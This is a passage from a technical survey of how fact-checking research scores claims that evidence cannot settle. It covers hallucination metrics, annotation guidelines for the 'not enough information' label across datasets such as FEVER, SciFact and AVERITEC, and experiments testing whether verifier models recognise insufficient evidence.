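When they compare models, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also report factual precision, defined as in FACTSCORE. An undecidable claim counts as a full failure in precision but only half an error in their hallucination score, and the two metrics sometimes rank models differently. On prompts of moderate difficulty, Llama 3.1 70B had slightly higher precision than the 405B version, at 75.8 against 75.1 per cent, but the 405B version had the slightly better hallucination score, at 0.70 against 0.71. Both gaps are tiny, and the square root in the hallucination score may account for part of the reversal.

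Another way to avoid undecidable claims is to let the verifier answer from memory when the search finds nothing. According to Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, the existing checker Factcheck-GPT does this. On their hardest prompts, it gave GPT-4o a precision of 87.4 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent from their own checker, which labels such claims undecidable. The two checkers also split text differently and ran on different models, so the rule explains only part of the gap.

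Factcheck-GPT could answer from memory, and its verdicts generally matched the annotators' more often than those of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' checker when both received the same claims. But a verifier that answers from memory may share the misconceptions of the model it is checking. For example, one generated answer described "Prompt Engineering" as a platform for designing and testing prompts, when it is the practice of writing them. Factcheck-GPT marked the claim as supported, while Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' checker, which relied on search results, marked it as contradicted.

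### Giving each claim a probability

A checker can also give a probability instead of a verdict. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) starts every claim at a probability of 0.5, to avoid assuming anything about the answer, and every retrieved passage at 0.99, because the knowledge source is assumed to be reliable. A language model then judges whether each passage entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it, and gives its confidence in each judgement. The program combines these judgements into one probability that the claim is true.

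In the worked example, one passage entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The odds of the claim, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, start at 1. The first passage multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the second by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The resulting odds of 0.44 correspond to a probability of 0.31. Allowing for the 1 per cent chance that either passage is wrong gives the published figure of 0.32. If a third passage contradicts the second, the second counts for much less and the probability rises to 0.59. A three-way verdict would probably record "conflicting evidence" in both cases.

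Neither an unrelated passage nor a search that finds nothing affects the calculation. A claim without relevant evidence therefore stays at its starting value of 0.5, and Marinescu and colleagues call it undecided. This follows from Bayes' rule if finding no evidence is equally likely for true and false claims. That assumption is wrong wherever the source would usually have recorded a true claim. Starting at 0.5 is also an assumption, because it implies that half of the undecided claims are false, the same guess as α = 0.5.

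A claim counts as supported if it is more likely to be true than false, and the headline score, precision, is the share of all claims that are supported. The exact probabilities therefore have little influence on the score. An undecided claim has a probability of exactly 0.5, so it does not count as supported and lowers precision, as it does in FACTSCORE.

Marinescu and colleagues add a second measure, which uses the probabilities directly:

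E = −(1/*n*) × Σ P(*a*) log P(*a*)

The sum runs over all the claims *a* in the answer. The paper describes it as a form of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and interprets values near 0 as a sign of a truthful answer. If every claim is undecided, E is 0.1505, which is −0.5 times the base-10 logarithm of 0.5. If every claim is certainly true, E is 0. The paper states that E is infinite if every claim is certainly false, but the formula gives 0 in that case too, because P log P approaches 0 as P does. A claim contributes 0.041 when its probability is 0.9, 0.151 when it is 0.5, 0.100 when it is 0.1 and 0.020 when it is 0.01. An answer full of firmly refuted claims would therefore score almost as well as a perfect one, and better than one whose claims were all undecided.

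E is 0.063 for the 320 claims, with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.5 for the three verdicts. It would be the same if the nine contradicted claims had been supported. Marinescu and colleagues report that E falls as the number of supported claims rises. That holds in tests where the verifier refutes few claims, as their larger verifiers did, but a model that is often plainly wrong could still have a low E.

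### Leaving unresolved claims out, and reporting how many

Precision among resolved claims can reward a system for writing claims that are hard to check. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose to prevent this by publishing such a score only together with the share of claims that it covers. Their proposal concerns systems that attach evidence to what they write. A human evaluator examines the evidence for each claim and gives a score of 2 for full support, 1 for partial support, 0 for no support or U if the evidence cannot be assessed, for example because the page is inaccessible. Claims with no evidence attached form a separate group. From the counts, they calculate

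claim support rate = (claims scored 2) / (all claims)

assessment coverage = (claims scored 2, 1 or 0) / (all claims)

conditional support rate = (claims scored 2) / (claims scored 2, 1 or 0)

The claim support rate is the product of the other two figures, so readers can calculate any one of the three from the other two. Ozturk and Aydiner make it the primary measure because a system cannot raise it by hiding evidence or leaving claims without any. The conditional rate measures how good the evidence is where someone can inspect it. If nobody can assess any claim, the conditional rate is reported as "not estimable" rather than zero.

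Suppose the biography of Ilse Varga had cited a page for each of its four claims. The local-history page fully supports her childhood in Szeged, so that claim scores 2. The register gives a different graduation year, so that claim scores 0 and the contradiction is noted separately. The page on Makó's bridges confirms the footbridge but not its designer, so that claim scores 1. The link for the evening classes is dead, so that claim is marked U. The support rate is then 25 per cent, assessment coverage 75 per cent and the conditional support rate 33 per cent. Precision among resolved claims would be 50 per cent, because it excludes both the evening-classes claim and the footbridge claim.

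The difference is larger for the 320 claims. Treating all 135 inconclusive claims as unassessable would give a support rate of 55 per cent, a coverage of 58 per cent and a conditional rate of 95 per cent. But the annotators could read the search results for most of these claims, and the results did not establish them. Ozturk and Aydiner's rubric would give such claims a 0 or a 1, which would bring the conditional rate much closer to 55 per cent. Coverage and the conditional rate are informative only if evaluators agree on when evidence is unassessable rather than insufficient.

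The scheme comes close to scoring whether the writer met the burden of proof, because it checks whether the writer supplied grounds for each claim. It is still only a protocol, and Ozturk and Aydiner report no completed evaluation with it. Both work for the organisation that develops the system the scheme was designed for.

A checker can also leave unresolved claims out of any single score and refer them to a person. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) does this for claims in research papers. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and for an unverified claim it lists the missing material, such as code or data. In a test on 300 papers against general-purpose AI agents with the same instructions, it wrongly labelled 6.8 per cent of the flawed or questioned claims as supported, compared with 15.3 per cent for OpenAI's Codex, the next best. It also recognised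 fewer of the sound claims, 77.6 per cent against 81.7. Yue and colleagues were right to publish both rates, because a system that may withhold a verdict can avoid false approvals partly by approving fewer claims.

### One set of verdicts, four error rates

Each of these rules can now be expressed as a value of *q*. Applied to the 320 claims, they give the following error rates.

| Treatment of the 135 unresolved claims | Share assumed false (*q*) | Error rate |
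|---|---|---|
| Count only contradicted claims as errors | 0% | 9/320 = 2.8% |
| Leave unresolved claims out | 4.9% | 9/185 = 4.9% |
| Count each as half an error | 50% | 76.5/320 = 23.9% |
| Count each as an error | 100% | 144/320 = 45.0% |

Leaving unresolved claims out of the score gives the same figure as assuming that they are false exactly as often as resolved ones. Here, that would mean only about 7 of the 135 are false. With them left out, precision is 95 per cent, compared with a supported share of 55 per cent for the same claims and verdicts.

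The first and last rows are the lower and upper bounds on the true error rate, assuming the annotators' definite verdicts are correct. The rate is 2.8 per cent if every unresolved claim is true and 45 per cent if every one is false. The gap between the bounds, 42 percentage points, is the share of claims left unresolved. Unlike a margin of error, this gap does not shrink just because researchers check more claims, and 3,200 claims with the same mix of verdicts would have the same bounds as 320. Only information about the unresolved claims can narrow it.

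### What would narrow the bounds

The most direct method is to investigate a random sample of the unresolved claims more thoroughly. If researchers settled 50 of the 135 and found 20 false, the usual 95 per cent margin for such a sample would put *q* between about 0.29 and 0.51. The error rate would then lie between 15 and 24 per cent, a range of 9 points instead of 42.

Borrowing a value of *q* from another study takes less work but is riskier. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' overall figure of 43 per cent would give the 320 claims an error rate of 21 per cent, and their figures for individual models would give between 16 and 23 per cent. But their checker could refine its search over several rounds, while Song and colleagues searched only once for each claim, so the claims left unresolved may not be alike. Some of the 43 per cent may also not have been false. In a larger exercise in Fatahi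 Bayat and colleagues' study, annotators had only two labels, "Factual" and "Other", and "Other" covered both refuted claims and those they could not settle. If they labelled the 570 claims in the same way, 43 per cent is an upper limit on the share that were false.

Researchers could also measure how often the check confirms claims that they already know to be true. If it confirmed 70 per cent of them, the 176 supported claims would be 70 per cent of the true claims in the set. That would mean about 251 true claims and an error rate of about 21 per cent. This calculation doesn't depend on how often the check refutes false claims, as long as it never supports one. The bounds correspond to confirmation rates of 57 and 100 per cent. Choosing the test claims is difficult because evidence for them must be as hard to find as evidence for the true claims that models write. Facts copied from an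 encyclopedia would be too easy to confirm, which would make the estimated confirmation rate too high, the estimated number of true claims too low and the estimated error rate too high.

A better search reduces the number of unresolved claims. Retrieving more results for the same query has diminishing returns. Song and colleagues' annotators found that the first Google result supported or contradicted the claim in 35.6 per cent of cases and the tenth in only 13.3 per cent. Searching a broader source can help much more. Marinescu and colleagues checked answers to 200 history questions, with about 22 claims in each answer, against Wikipedia and against Google results. With Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, about 10 claims per answer stayed undecided on Wikipedia and about 3 on Google. The gap between the bounds therefore fell from nearly half of all claims to about a seventh.

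Reusing evidence across claims also improved their results. In a test on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, with about 31 claims each, their simplest version checked each claim only against the passages found for it and left 16 claims per biography undecided. A version that checked each claim against every passage retrieved for the biography left 9 undecided, because a passage found for one claim often settled another. Its verdicts also matched human labels better, scoring 0.83 against 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

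However, the bounds hold only if the definite verdicts are correct, and a checker can leave fewer claims unresolved by judging too readily. When Marinescu and colleagues replaced the large verifier with a much smaller language model, the version that pooled passages marked 16 claims per biography as contradicted and 10 as supported, leaving only 4 undecided. These verdicts put the error rate between about 53 and 67 per cent, a range less than half as wide as the large verifier's. But human annotators had found support in Wikipedia for about 20 claims per biography, so at most 11 could have been false, an error rate of no more than 38 per cent.

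## How human annotators have applied the "not enough information" label

These error rates depend on which claims a checker leaves unresolved. Human annotators made that decision first, when they labelled the datasets that researchers use to train and test checkers. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vladika and Matthes, 2023) surveys the datasets for scientific claims. Most of them follow FEVER, a large dataset built from Wikipedia, in using three labels: supported, refuted and "not enough information" (NEI). But the meaning of NEI varies between datasets.

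### What the annotators could read

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) based the 185,445 claims in *FEVER* on the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators turned sentences into short claims and then wrote altered versions, for example by negating a claim or making it more specific. Annotators who knew a claim's source page, but not its source sentence, then looked for evidence. They could read the opening sections of that page and the pages it linked to, and add that of any other page. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Annotators were to choose "not enough information" if no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, because it was too general or too specific. They gave this label to 48,971 claims, or 26 per cent.

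Annotators searched much less text than that rule covered, and those who saw only opening sections could not know whether the rest of an article settled the claim. As a test, expert annotators searched the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for evidence on 1 per cent of the claims. The ordinary annotators had found 72 per cent of the sentences that the experts found. Much of the shortfall was harmless. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, for example, an expert added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of his films. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 claims and found only four with the wrong label. The labels therefore mostly followed the guidelines, but neither test measured how many "not enough information" claims a longer search would have settled.

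*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims about biomedical research. Experts and students wrote the claims by rewording sentences in which one scientific paper cites another, and an expert negated some to produce false claims. Annotators read only the abstracts of the papers cited for each claim, which for 1,278 claims meant a single abstract. For 516 claims, or 37 per cent, they found no abstract that supported or refuted the claim.

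Many of those 516 claims are probably true. Scientists had cited a paper for them, and Wadden and colleagues expected a cited paper to support the claim unless the citing authors were mistaken. The evidence may have been in the body of the paper, but they used only abstracts because annotators in earlier work on full documents had often disagreed and abstracts were quicker to label. Each label describes one claim and one abstract, because judging whether a claim was true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts. In *SciFact-Open* (2022), which builds on this dataset, every abstract that neither supports nor refutes a claim is NEI by default. An abstract about an unrelated disease therefore gets the same label as one that studied the right question and reached no clear answer.

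### The line between "refuted" and "not enough information"

Annotators can have all the relevant evidence and still disagree about whether it refutes a claim. For *HOVER*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) collected 26,171 claims whose evidence comes from up to four Wikipedia articles. Annotators received the relevant sentences and had to choose a label without using outside knowledge. One claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film directed by an American. The evidence was that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, one of Bale's films, in 2010. (It actually came out in 2008, but the date doesn't affect the reasoning.)

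Jiang and colleagues class the claim as NEI because it is only that Bale starred in some 2010 film by an American director. The evidence covers one film, directed by Nolan, who is English, and Bale could have made another that year with an American director. To refute the claim, a checker would need a complete list of his 2010 films and the nationality of each director. The same evidence would refute the claim that *The Dark Knight* had an American director. The original claim is true, so "refuted" would have been wrong. Bale also starred in *The Fighter*, a 2010 film by the American director David O. Russell.

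Annotators found the "not enough information" (NEI) label hard to apply, even with detailed rules and many examples. Five people labelled each claim, and Jiang and colleagues dropped 2,222 claims on which no three of them agreed. When another annotator labelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63 per cent of the labels matched the majority's. Because people could not reliably tell "refuted" from NEI, Jiang and colleagues merged them into one class, "not supported", and 90 per cent of the labels then matched. About 27 of the 37 mismatches were therefore disagreements over whether a claim was refuted or unproven. The published dataset has 11,148 claims in the merged class and no separate count of NEI claims. Song and colleagues merged the same two classes for VERISCORE because contradictions were rare.

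Schlichtkrull and colleagues kept the labels separate in AVERITEC and wrote detailed guidance on choosing between them. Their 25 annotators worked on 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. One annotator extracted the claim. Another broke it into questions and answered them, using a search tool meant to return only pages published before the claim. A third gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the last two disagreed, new annotators repeated their work, and the claim was dropped from the dataset if there was a second disagreement. Annotators who had not found enough evidence after ten minutes could stop and choose a label.

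Fact-checking organisations often rate a claim false because nothing supports it. The annotators had to label such claims "not enough evidence" whatever the organisation had decided, but they could choose "refuted" if the claim was extremely unlikely. Three examples from the guidelines depend on whether a true claim would have left a trace:

- One claim was that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators found no earlier one, but records of it might not be online, so the label is "not enough evidence".
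- Another was that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. Annotators found no announcement. If the government had regularly published its announcements in English, the label would be "refuted". But its usual channels did not publish in English, so an announcement could exist that annotators had missed.
- A third was that Shakira is Canadian. Sources describe her as Colombian, and none mentions any connection with Canada. So much has been written about her that annotators may choose "refuted".

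Thorne and colleagues used the same claim about Shakira in their guidance for FEVER and recommended NEI, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to rely on world knowledge. To refute the claim, annotators would have needed more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had refused her citizenship. The two sets of guidelines differ on whether a source's silence can refute a claim, not on the facts about Shakira. In effect, AVERITEC's guidelines let annotators apply Bayes' rule informally.

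They also encourage annotators to check that a true claim would have left evidence. For a claim that the Reserve Bank of India had banned 2,000-rupee notes and introduced 1,000-rupee ones, the annotator first established that the bank posts all its official communications on its website, then asked whether the announcement was there. Failing to find it is good evidence against the claim because the site should be complete. The Kenyan claim, by contrast, is a denial, so the failed search counts slightly in its favour.

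A second group labelled 100 AVERITEC claims again to measure agreement. Randolph's kappa was 0.619, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four labels, this means the two groups agreed on about 71 claims. Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label, was 0.503. It was 0.68 for FEVER and 0.63 for HOVER, but HOVER's figure excludes the claims that Jiang and colleagues had dropped for lack of a majority. These scores cover all the labels together, so they do not measure agreement on NEI in particular.

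### One label, several meanings

In some datasets, NEI has little to do with missing information. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) built *CHEF* from 10,000 claims on Chinese fact-checking and news sites. Many of the articles gave no explicit rating, so annotators read each one and chose a label. Under the guidelines, a claim was NEI if the article's conclusion was "mostly true", "partially true", "mostly false" or mixed. A claim could therefore be NEI because half of it was well documented and the other half clearly false. Annotators then searched Google results for evidence sentences and found nothing relevant for 5.6 per cent of the claims, which Hu and colleagues discarded. CHEF therefore leaves out the claims that would be the clearest cases of NEI in other datasets. AVERITEC has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims with conflicting evidence and for true claims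 that mislead by omission.

Even without mixed verdicts, the label covers at least three situations. The search may have found nothing, as with Ilse Varga's evening classes, or only partial evidence, as with the footbridge. The evidence may also describe the question as open. Vladika and Matthes found this meaning in some scientific datasets, where a source states or implies that nobody yet knows enough to decide. In Varga's case, an example would be a history of Makó reporting that the footbridge's designer is unknown.

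The difference affects how a claim should be scored. A better search might settle either of the first two cases. In the third, the search has succeeded, and its result is a good reason to lower the biography's score. A text that states the designer's name as fact is overconfident even if the name turns out to be right. None of the five datasets in the table below has a separate label for the third case.

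| Dataset | What annotators consulted | What NEI means | Claims labelled NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Opening sections of Wikipedia pages | Nothing in Wikipedia decides the claim | 48,971 (26%) |
| SciFact | Abstracts of the cited papers | No cited abstract decides the claim | 516 (37%) |
| HOVER | Selected sentences from Wikipedia | The sentences neither establish nor exclude the claim | Merged with "refuted" |
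| CHEF | A fact-checking or news article, then Google results | Evidence is insufficient, or the verdict is mixed | 1,442 (14%) |
| AVERITEC | Web pages, mostly older than the claim | Evidence is missing or leaves part of the claim open | About 380 (8%) |

Hand labels are good evidence of how people apply the NEI label under a given set of instructions, but they don't establish how many NEI claims are true. The origins of the claims suggest that this share varies widely. SciFact's claims mostly restate what scientists had written with a citation, while AVERITEC's come from organisations that look for falsehoods, and a fact-checker had already ruled some of its NEI claims false. NEI claims could therefore be mostly true in SciFact and mostly false in AVERITEC.

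### Three minutes in a medical database

Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) studied failed searches for evidence in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* They took 1,448 claims from 572 Twitter posts. Each claim linked two medical terms, as in "dantrolene treats malignant hyperthermia". Two annotators, who had experience with biomedical posts but no medical training, searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. They began with a ready-made query that combined the two terms, and read the titles and abstracts of the first five results. They could then reword the query. If the annotators found no evidence after three minutes, they labelled the claim "unverifiable".

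| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 679 | 46.9% |
| Partially supported | 224 | 15.5% |
| Partially refuted | 38 | 2.6% |
| Refuted | 60 | 4.1% |
| Unverifiable | 447 | 30.9% |

Annotators had separate labels for evidence that was narrower than the claim, so "unverifiable" mostly means that the search found nothing. If they had also put the partial verdicts under "not enough information", 49 per cent of claims would have been unresolved instead of 31 per cent. Rewording the search queries made about as much difference. The ready-made query was enough for 757 of the 1,001 claims that annotators resolved, and the other 244 needed rewording. Without the three minutes for rewording, 48 per cent of claims would have been unresolved. In a sample of 50 successful rewordings, the most common change was from slang to a standard term, such as "Rona" to "corona".

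For each unverifiable claim, the annotators also rated how confident they were that evidence existed. They could not judge in 54 per cent of cases. In about 21 per cent, they were pretty or very confident that evidence existed, although they had not found it. In about 24 per cent, they were pretty or very confident that none existed, and these claims were ambiguous or very general. Wührl and colleagues did not test these ratings with a longer search, and they warn that PubMed may lack evidence that exists elsewhere.

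Negation was the clearest sign that a claim might not be supported. Claims that something causes or treats a condition were mostly supported, while claims that it does not were mostly refuted or unverifiable. Both differences were statistically significant. One likely reason is that researchers seldom publish findings of no effect. Claims of positive and negative influence showed no such gap, probably because researchers would also report a harmful influence. Vague wording also seemed to make claims harder to verify. A claim that "inappropriate cleaning methods" cause outbreaks was unverifiable, but so was the more specific claim that the drug NAC is unsafe in pregnancy.

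Wührl and colleagues then trained a language model to predict from a claim's wording whether annotators would find evidence. It identified only 18 per cent of the unverifiable claims, so wording alone was a poor guide to whether a search would fail. For the verifiable claims, it scored 0.82 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. They call this result reliable, but always answering "verifiable" would score about the same, because roughly 70 per cent of the claims were verifiable.

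Nine students without medical training and ten people with a medical background checked the same ten claims. Agreement was low within each group (kappas of 0.24 and 0.22). The groups' majority verdicts matched on eight claims, five of which both groups judged unverifiable. On the other two, the medical group found support and the students found none. Ten claims are too few to measure the value of expertise, but these two show that "unverifiable" can depend on who is searching.

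### Claims that nobody has refuted yet

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that, for some false claims, no searcher could have found a refutation at the time. For example, nobody had a reason to deny that COVID-19 vaccines kill sharks until the rumour spread. Misinformation tends to appear where people want answers and reliable ones are scarce, so counter-evidence is normally missing in the first days of a rumour.

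To find out how professionals cope, Glockner and colleagues read 100 fact-checks of false or mostly false claims from two American websites, PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved scam pages, impostor messages or images, and sorted the rest by the main method of refutation:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's own source or reasoning did not support it | 35 | 46.7% |
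| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Reported that no trusted evidence supported it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 | 1.3% |

An interview transcript was enough to refute the claim that Ron DeSantis was never asked about the coronavirus. No comparable statistics existed for the claim that 90 per cent of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, so fact-checkers refuted it by tracing the figure to a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. This method worked for about two thirds of the claims, but it requires knowing where the claimant got the idea. Only five of the 75 rulings rested on a lack of support alone, and AVERITEC's rules would label most claims of that kind "not enough evidence".

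Once a fact-check is published, it also becomes evidence against the claim, so a dataset that includes these articles makes the original task look easier than it was. Glockner and colleagues reviewed 16 datasets and found that each one with real misinformation either contained this leaked evidence or lacked enough evidence to justify its labels. To avoid such leaks, Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited their search by date, but about 6 per cent of the answers in one part of AVERITEC still came from fact-checking sites.

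FEVER avoids the problem because its false claims are altered Wikipedia sentences, so the original sentence often contradicts them. This also makes refutation look easier than it is for model-written claims. Among the FEVER claims that annotators did not mark as supported, 47 per cent were refuted, compared with 6 per cent for the model-written claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked.

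## Experiments on whether verifiers recognise insufficient evidence

Human annotators often disagree about when evidence is insufficient, and verifiers learn the "insufficient evidence" label from examples supplied by annotators and dataset builders. A verifier may therefore learn to recognise some other feature those examples share. Researchers can test for this by changing the evidence for a fixed claim and checking whether the verdict changes too.

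### Building an example of missing evidence

An example labelled "supported" or "refuted" includes the sentences that decide the claim. An NEI example has no such sentences, so whoever builds the dataset must choose what the verifier reads instead. Qiu and colleagues developed a test procedure, NEI-CAP, to measure how much that choice matters. They applied it mainly to SciFact's biomedical claims and built NEI examples in five ways. The claim that Ilse Varga designed the footbridge at Makó illustrates them:

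| Type of NEI example | What the verifier reads | For the footbridge claim |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker meaning "no evidence" | The marker alone |
| Random | A passage from an unrelated claim | A paragraph on crop diseases |
| Position-biased | Undecisive sentences from a predictable place in a document | The opening line of a page on Makó |
| Near miss | A passage that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it | The page on Makó's bridges, which names no designer |
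| Cited but undecisive | Other text from a document cited for the claim | A cited article's account of the opening ceremony |

They found the near misses with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages mainly by the words they share with a query. They trained a separate verifier on each type and tested every verifier on all five types. Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI claims, and only the evidence for the NEI claims differed between sets. No claim appeared in both training and testing. The main verifier was DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that classifies text but does not write it.

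The table gives each verifier's F1 score on the NEI label. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
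| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The verifier trained on placeholders had learned to spot the marker. It never recognised a near miss or a passage on a different subject as insufficient. Two other models of the same kind, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also scored exactly 1 on placeholders and 0 on near misses and cited passages in all five training runs. All three models would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that used placeholders for both training and testing.

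### The 54 human-checked cases

A near miss is a fair test only if the passage doesn't settle the claim. Two annotators therefore read 250 candidate examples, made up of near misses and cited passages, and found that the passage settled the claim in 27. In 195 of the other 223, the passage was related to the claim. Qiu and colleagues tested the verifiers on the 54 of these 195 that belonged to the test set. The correct verdict for all 54 was NEI.

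| Trained on | Labelled NEI (correct) | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Random | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Placeholder | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Position-biased | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The figures are approximate because there were only 54 cases. The rate for near-miss training could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 79 per cent, and the rate for placeholder training could be as high as 6.6 per cent, but the two ranges are still far apart.

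Most of the errors after placeholder training were false "supported" verdicts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a verifier can mistake overlap between the claim and the passage for support. That is plausible, but the balance of labels may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Supported claims outnumbered refuted ones by almost two to one in the test sets. If the training data were similar, a verifier that could no longer use the NEI label might choose "supported" about two times in three without considering the passage. DeBERTa's 87 per cent is well above that rate, but SciBERT's 57 per cent is below it. On HOVER, where Qiu and colleagues removed one of the facts that a claim needed, the figure for a verifier trained on placeholders was 43 per cent.

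One such error involved a HOVER claim that Brett Herron's team competed in two rugby competitions, the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. The verifier put the probability of support at 98 per cent, although one of the facts needed to establish the claim was missing.

Near-miss training also had a drawback. On the near-miss test, the verifier trained on near misses averaged an F1 of about 0.46 on the supported and refuted labels, and the one trained on cited passages averaged only about 0.28. Some of the two verifiers' success with the "not enough information" (NEI) label may therefore have come from using it too readily.

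### Mixed training and a larger model

Real datasets rarely contain only one type of NEI example, so Qiu and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on mixtures. A mixture of the three easy types (placeholder, random and position-biased) raised its success on the 54 cases only to 17.8 per cent. Near misses and cited passages together gave 77.0 per cent, and all five types gave 91.5 per cent. Even with the best mixture, F1 was about 0.90 on each of the easy types and 0.80 on the two hard ones.

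They then tested Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction-following language model. Without further training, it labelled 96.3 per cent of the 54 cases correctly, but it overused NEI. On the main test sets it gave this verdict to 45.3 per cent of the claims, when 34.5 per cent deserved it, and it called only 9.3 per cent refuted, when 22.6 per cent were. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 831 examples, in versions that differed only in the evidence attached to the NEI claims.

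| Qwen2.5-7B | F1 on placeholders | F1 on near misses and cited passages | Correct on the 54 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuned with placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned with near misses and cited passages | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% |
| Fine-tuned with all five types | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% |

Fine-tuning with placeholders almost eliminated an ability the model already had, while its score on placeholders rose to a perfect 1. Fine-tuning with all five types slightly lowered its success on the 54 cases but made it a better verifier overall. It then assigned the three labels in almost exactly their true proportions, and its F1 on refuted claims rose from 0.53 to 0.80. These results come from one model and one dataset. Qiu and colleagues had planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but dropped it because its verdicts changed too much with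 the order in which the labels were listed.

### The same claim with and without the deciding sentence

In another test, Qiu and colleagues showed verifiers each of 114 claims twice, once with sufficient evidence and once with insufficient evidence from the same document. A verifier succeeded on a claim only if it gave the right definite verdict in the first case and NEI in the second.

The ranking from the earlier tests did not hold here. DeBERTa trained on placeholders recognised 90 per cent of the undecisive passages, and DeBERTa trained on near misses recognised 66 per cent. Length probably explains much of this. The undecisive passages in the pairs averaged 24 tokens (words or parts of words), against 217 in the human-checked near misses and cited passages, so they looked more like placeholders. A simple program that used only features such as length and word overlap could tell the two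 sets apart with 99.7 per cent accuracy.

The pairs also revealed verifiers that almost always withheld a verdict. SciBERT trained on position-biased examples recognised every passage that did not settle the claim, but when given the deciding evidence it reached the right verdict only 0.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy on insufficient evidence is informative only alongside accuracy on sufficient evidence, because a program that always answered "not enough information" would get every insufficient case right.

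### Deleting a phrase from sufficient evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) started with evidence that settled a claim and deleted either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause. The remaining text was still grammatical and about the same subject, so it differed from the original evidence much less than an unrelated passage would. They avoided replacing words, because a new word could itself affect the verdict.

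One of their examples is the false claim that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence gives the year as 1935. If the words "in 1935" were removed, the evidence would still confirm that Dempster made the discovery but would no longer conflict with the claim.

Not every deletion matters, so annotators judged whether the shortened evidence was still enough. The researchers then tested three verifiers, trained on FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC, a dataset built from factual edits to Wikipedia. When the evidence was no longer sufficient, the verifiers did best with missing dates, noticing 63 per cent of those gaps, and worst with missing adverbs, noticing 21 per cent. An adverb can decide whether evidence supports a claim. For example, evidence that Richard Rutowski revised a screenplay would not establish another claim in the study, that he "heavily revised" it.

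Atanasova and colleagues also used the deletions as training data. This improved the detection of missing evidence by up to 17.8 points of F1, but raised ordinary fact-checking scores by only up to 2.6 points. Detecting missing evidence evidently has little effect on scores on standard test sets, so a verifier can rank highly on them without this ability.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied the same problem in systems that answer questions from retrieved text. They built an automatic rater to judge whether the text was enough to answer each question. Models often gave false answers even when the text was sufficient, and gave many correct answers when it was not. Pavlíček and colleagues, summarising the study, report that small models erred or declined to answer even with sufficient text, while large models tended to answer when they should have declined.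 Joren and colleagues then let the system withhold some answers, which reduced false answers among the questions it did answer by 2 to 10 per cent.

When a model answers correctly from insufficient text, the answer must come from memory, inference or luck. That may be welcome in question answering, but in fact-checking a "supported" verdict reached this way is misleading even if the claim is true, because it implies that the evidence establishes the claim.

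### Unresolved claims inside the supported share

Verifiers can learn from datasets to confuse word overlap with support. Atanasova and colleagues report that in FEVER, the overlap between the words of the claim and those of the evidence is 69 per cent for supported claims, 59 per cent for refuted ones and 54 per cent for NEI ones. Generated biographies can lead to the same mistake. An invented detail about Ilse Varga would still contain her name, her town and her profession, and a search for it would return pages that mention them.

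Each time a verifier makes this mistake, it counts an unresolved claim as supported. To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that verifiers with the error rates from the 54 cases had judged the 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked, and had agreed with the annotators on all the supported and contradicted ones.

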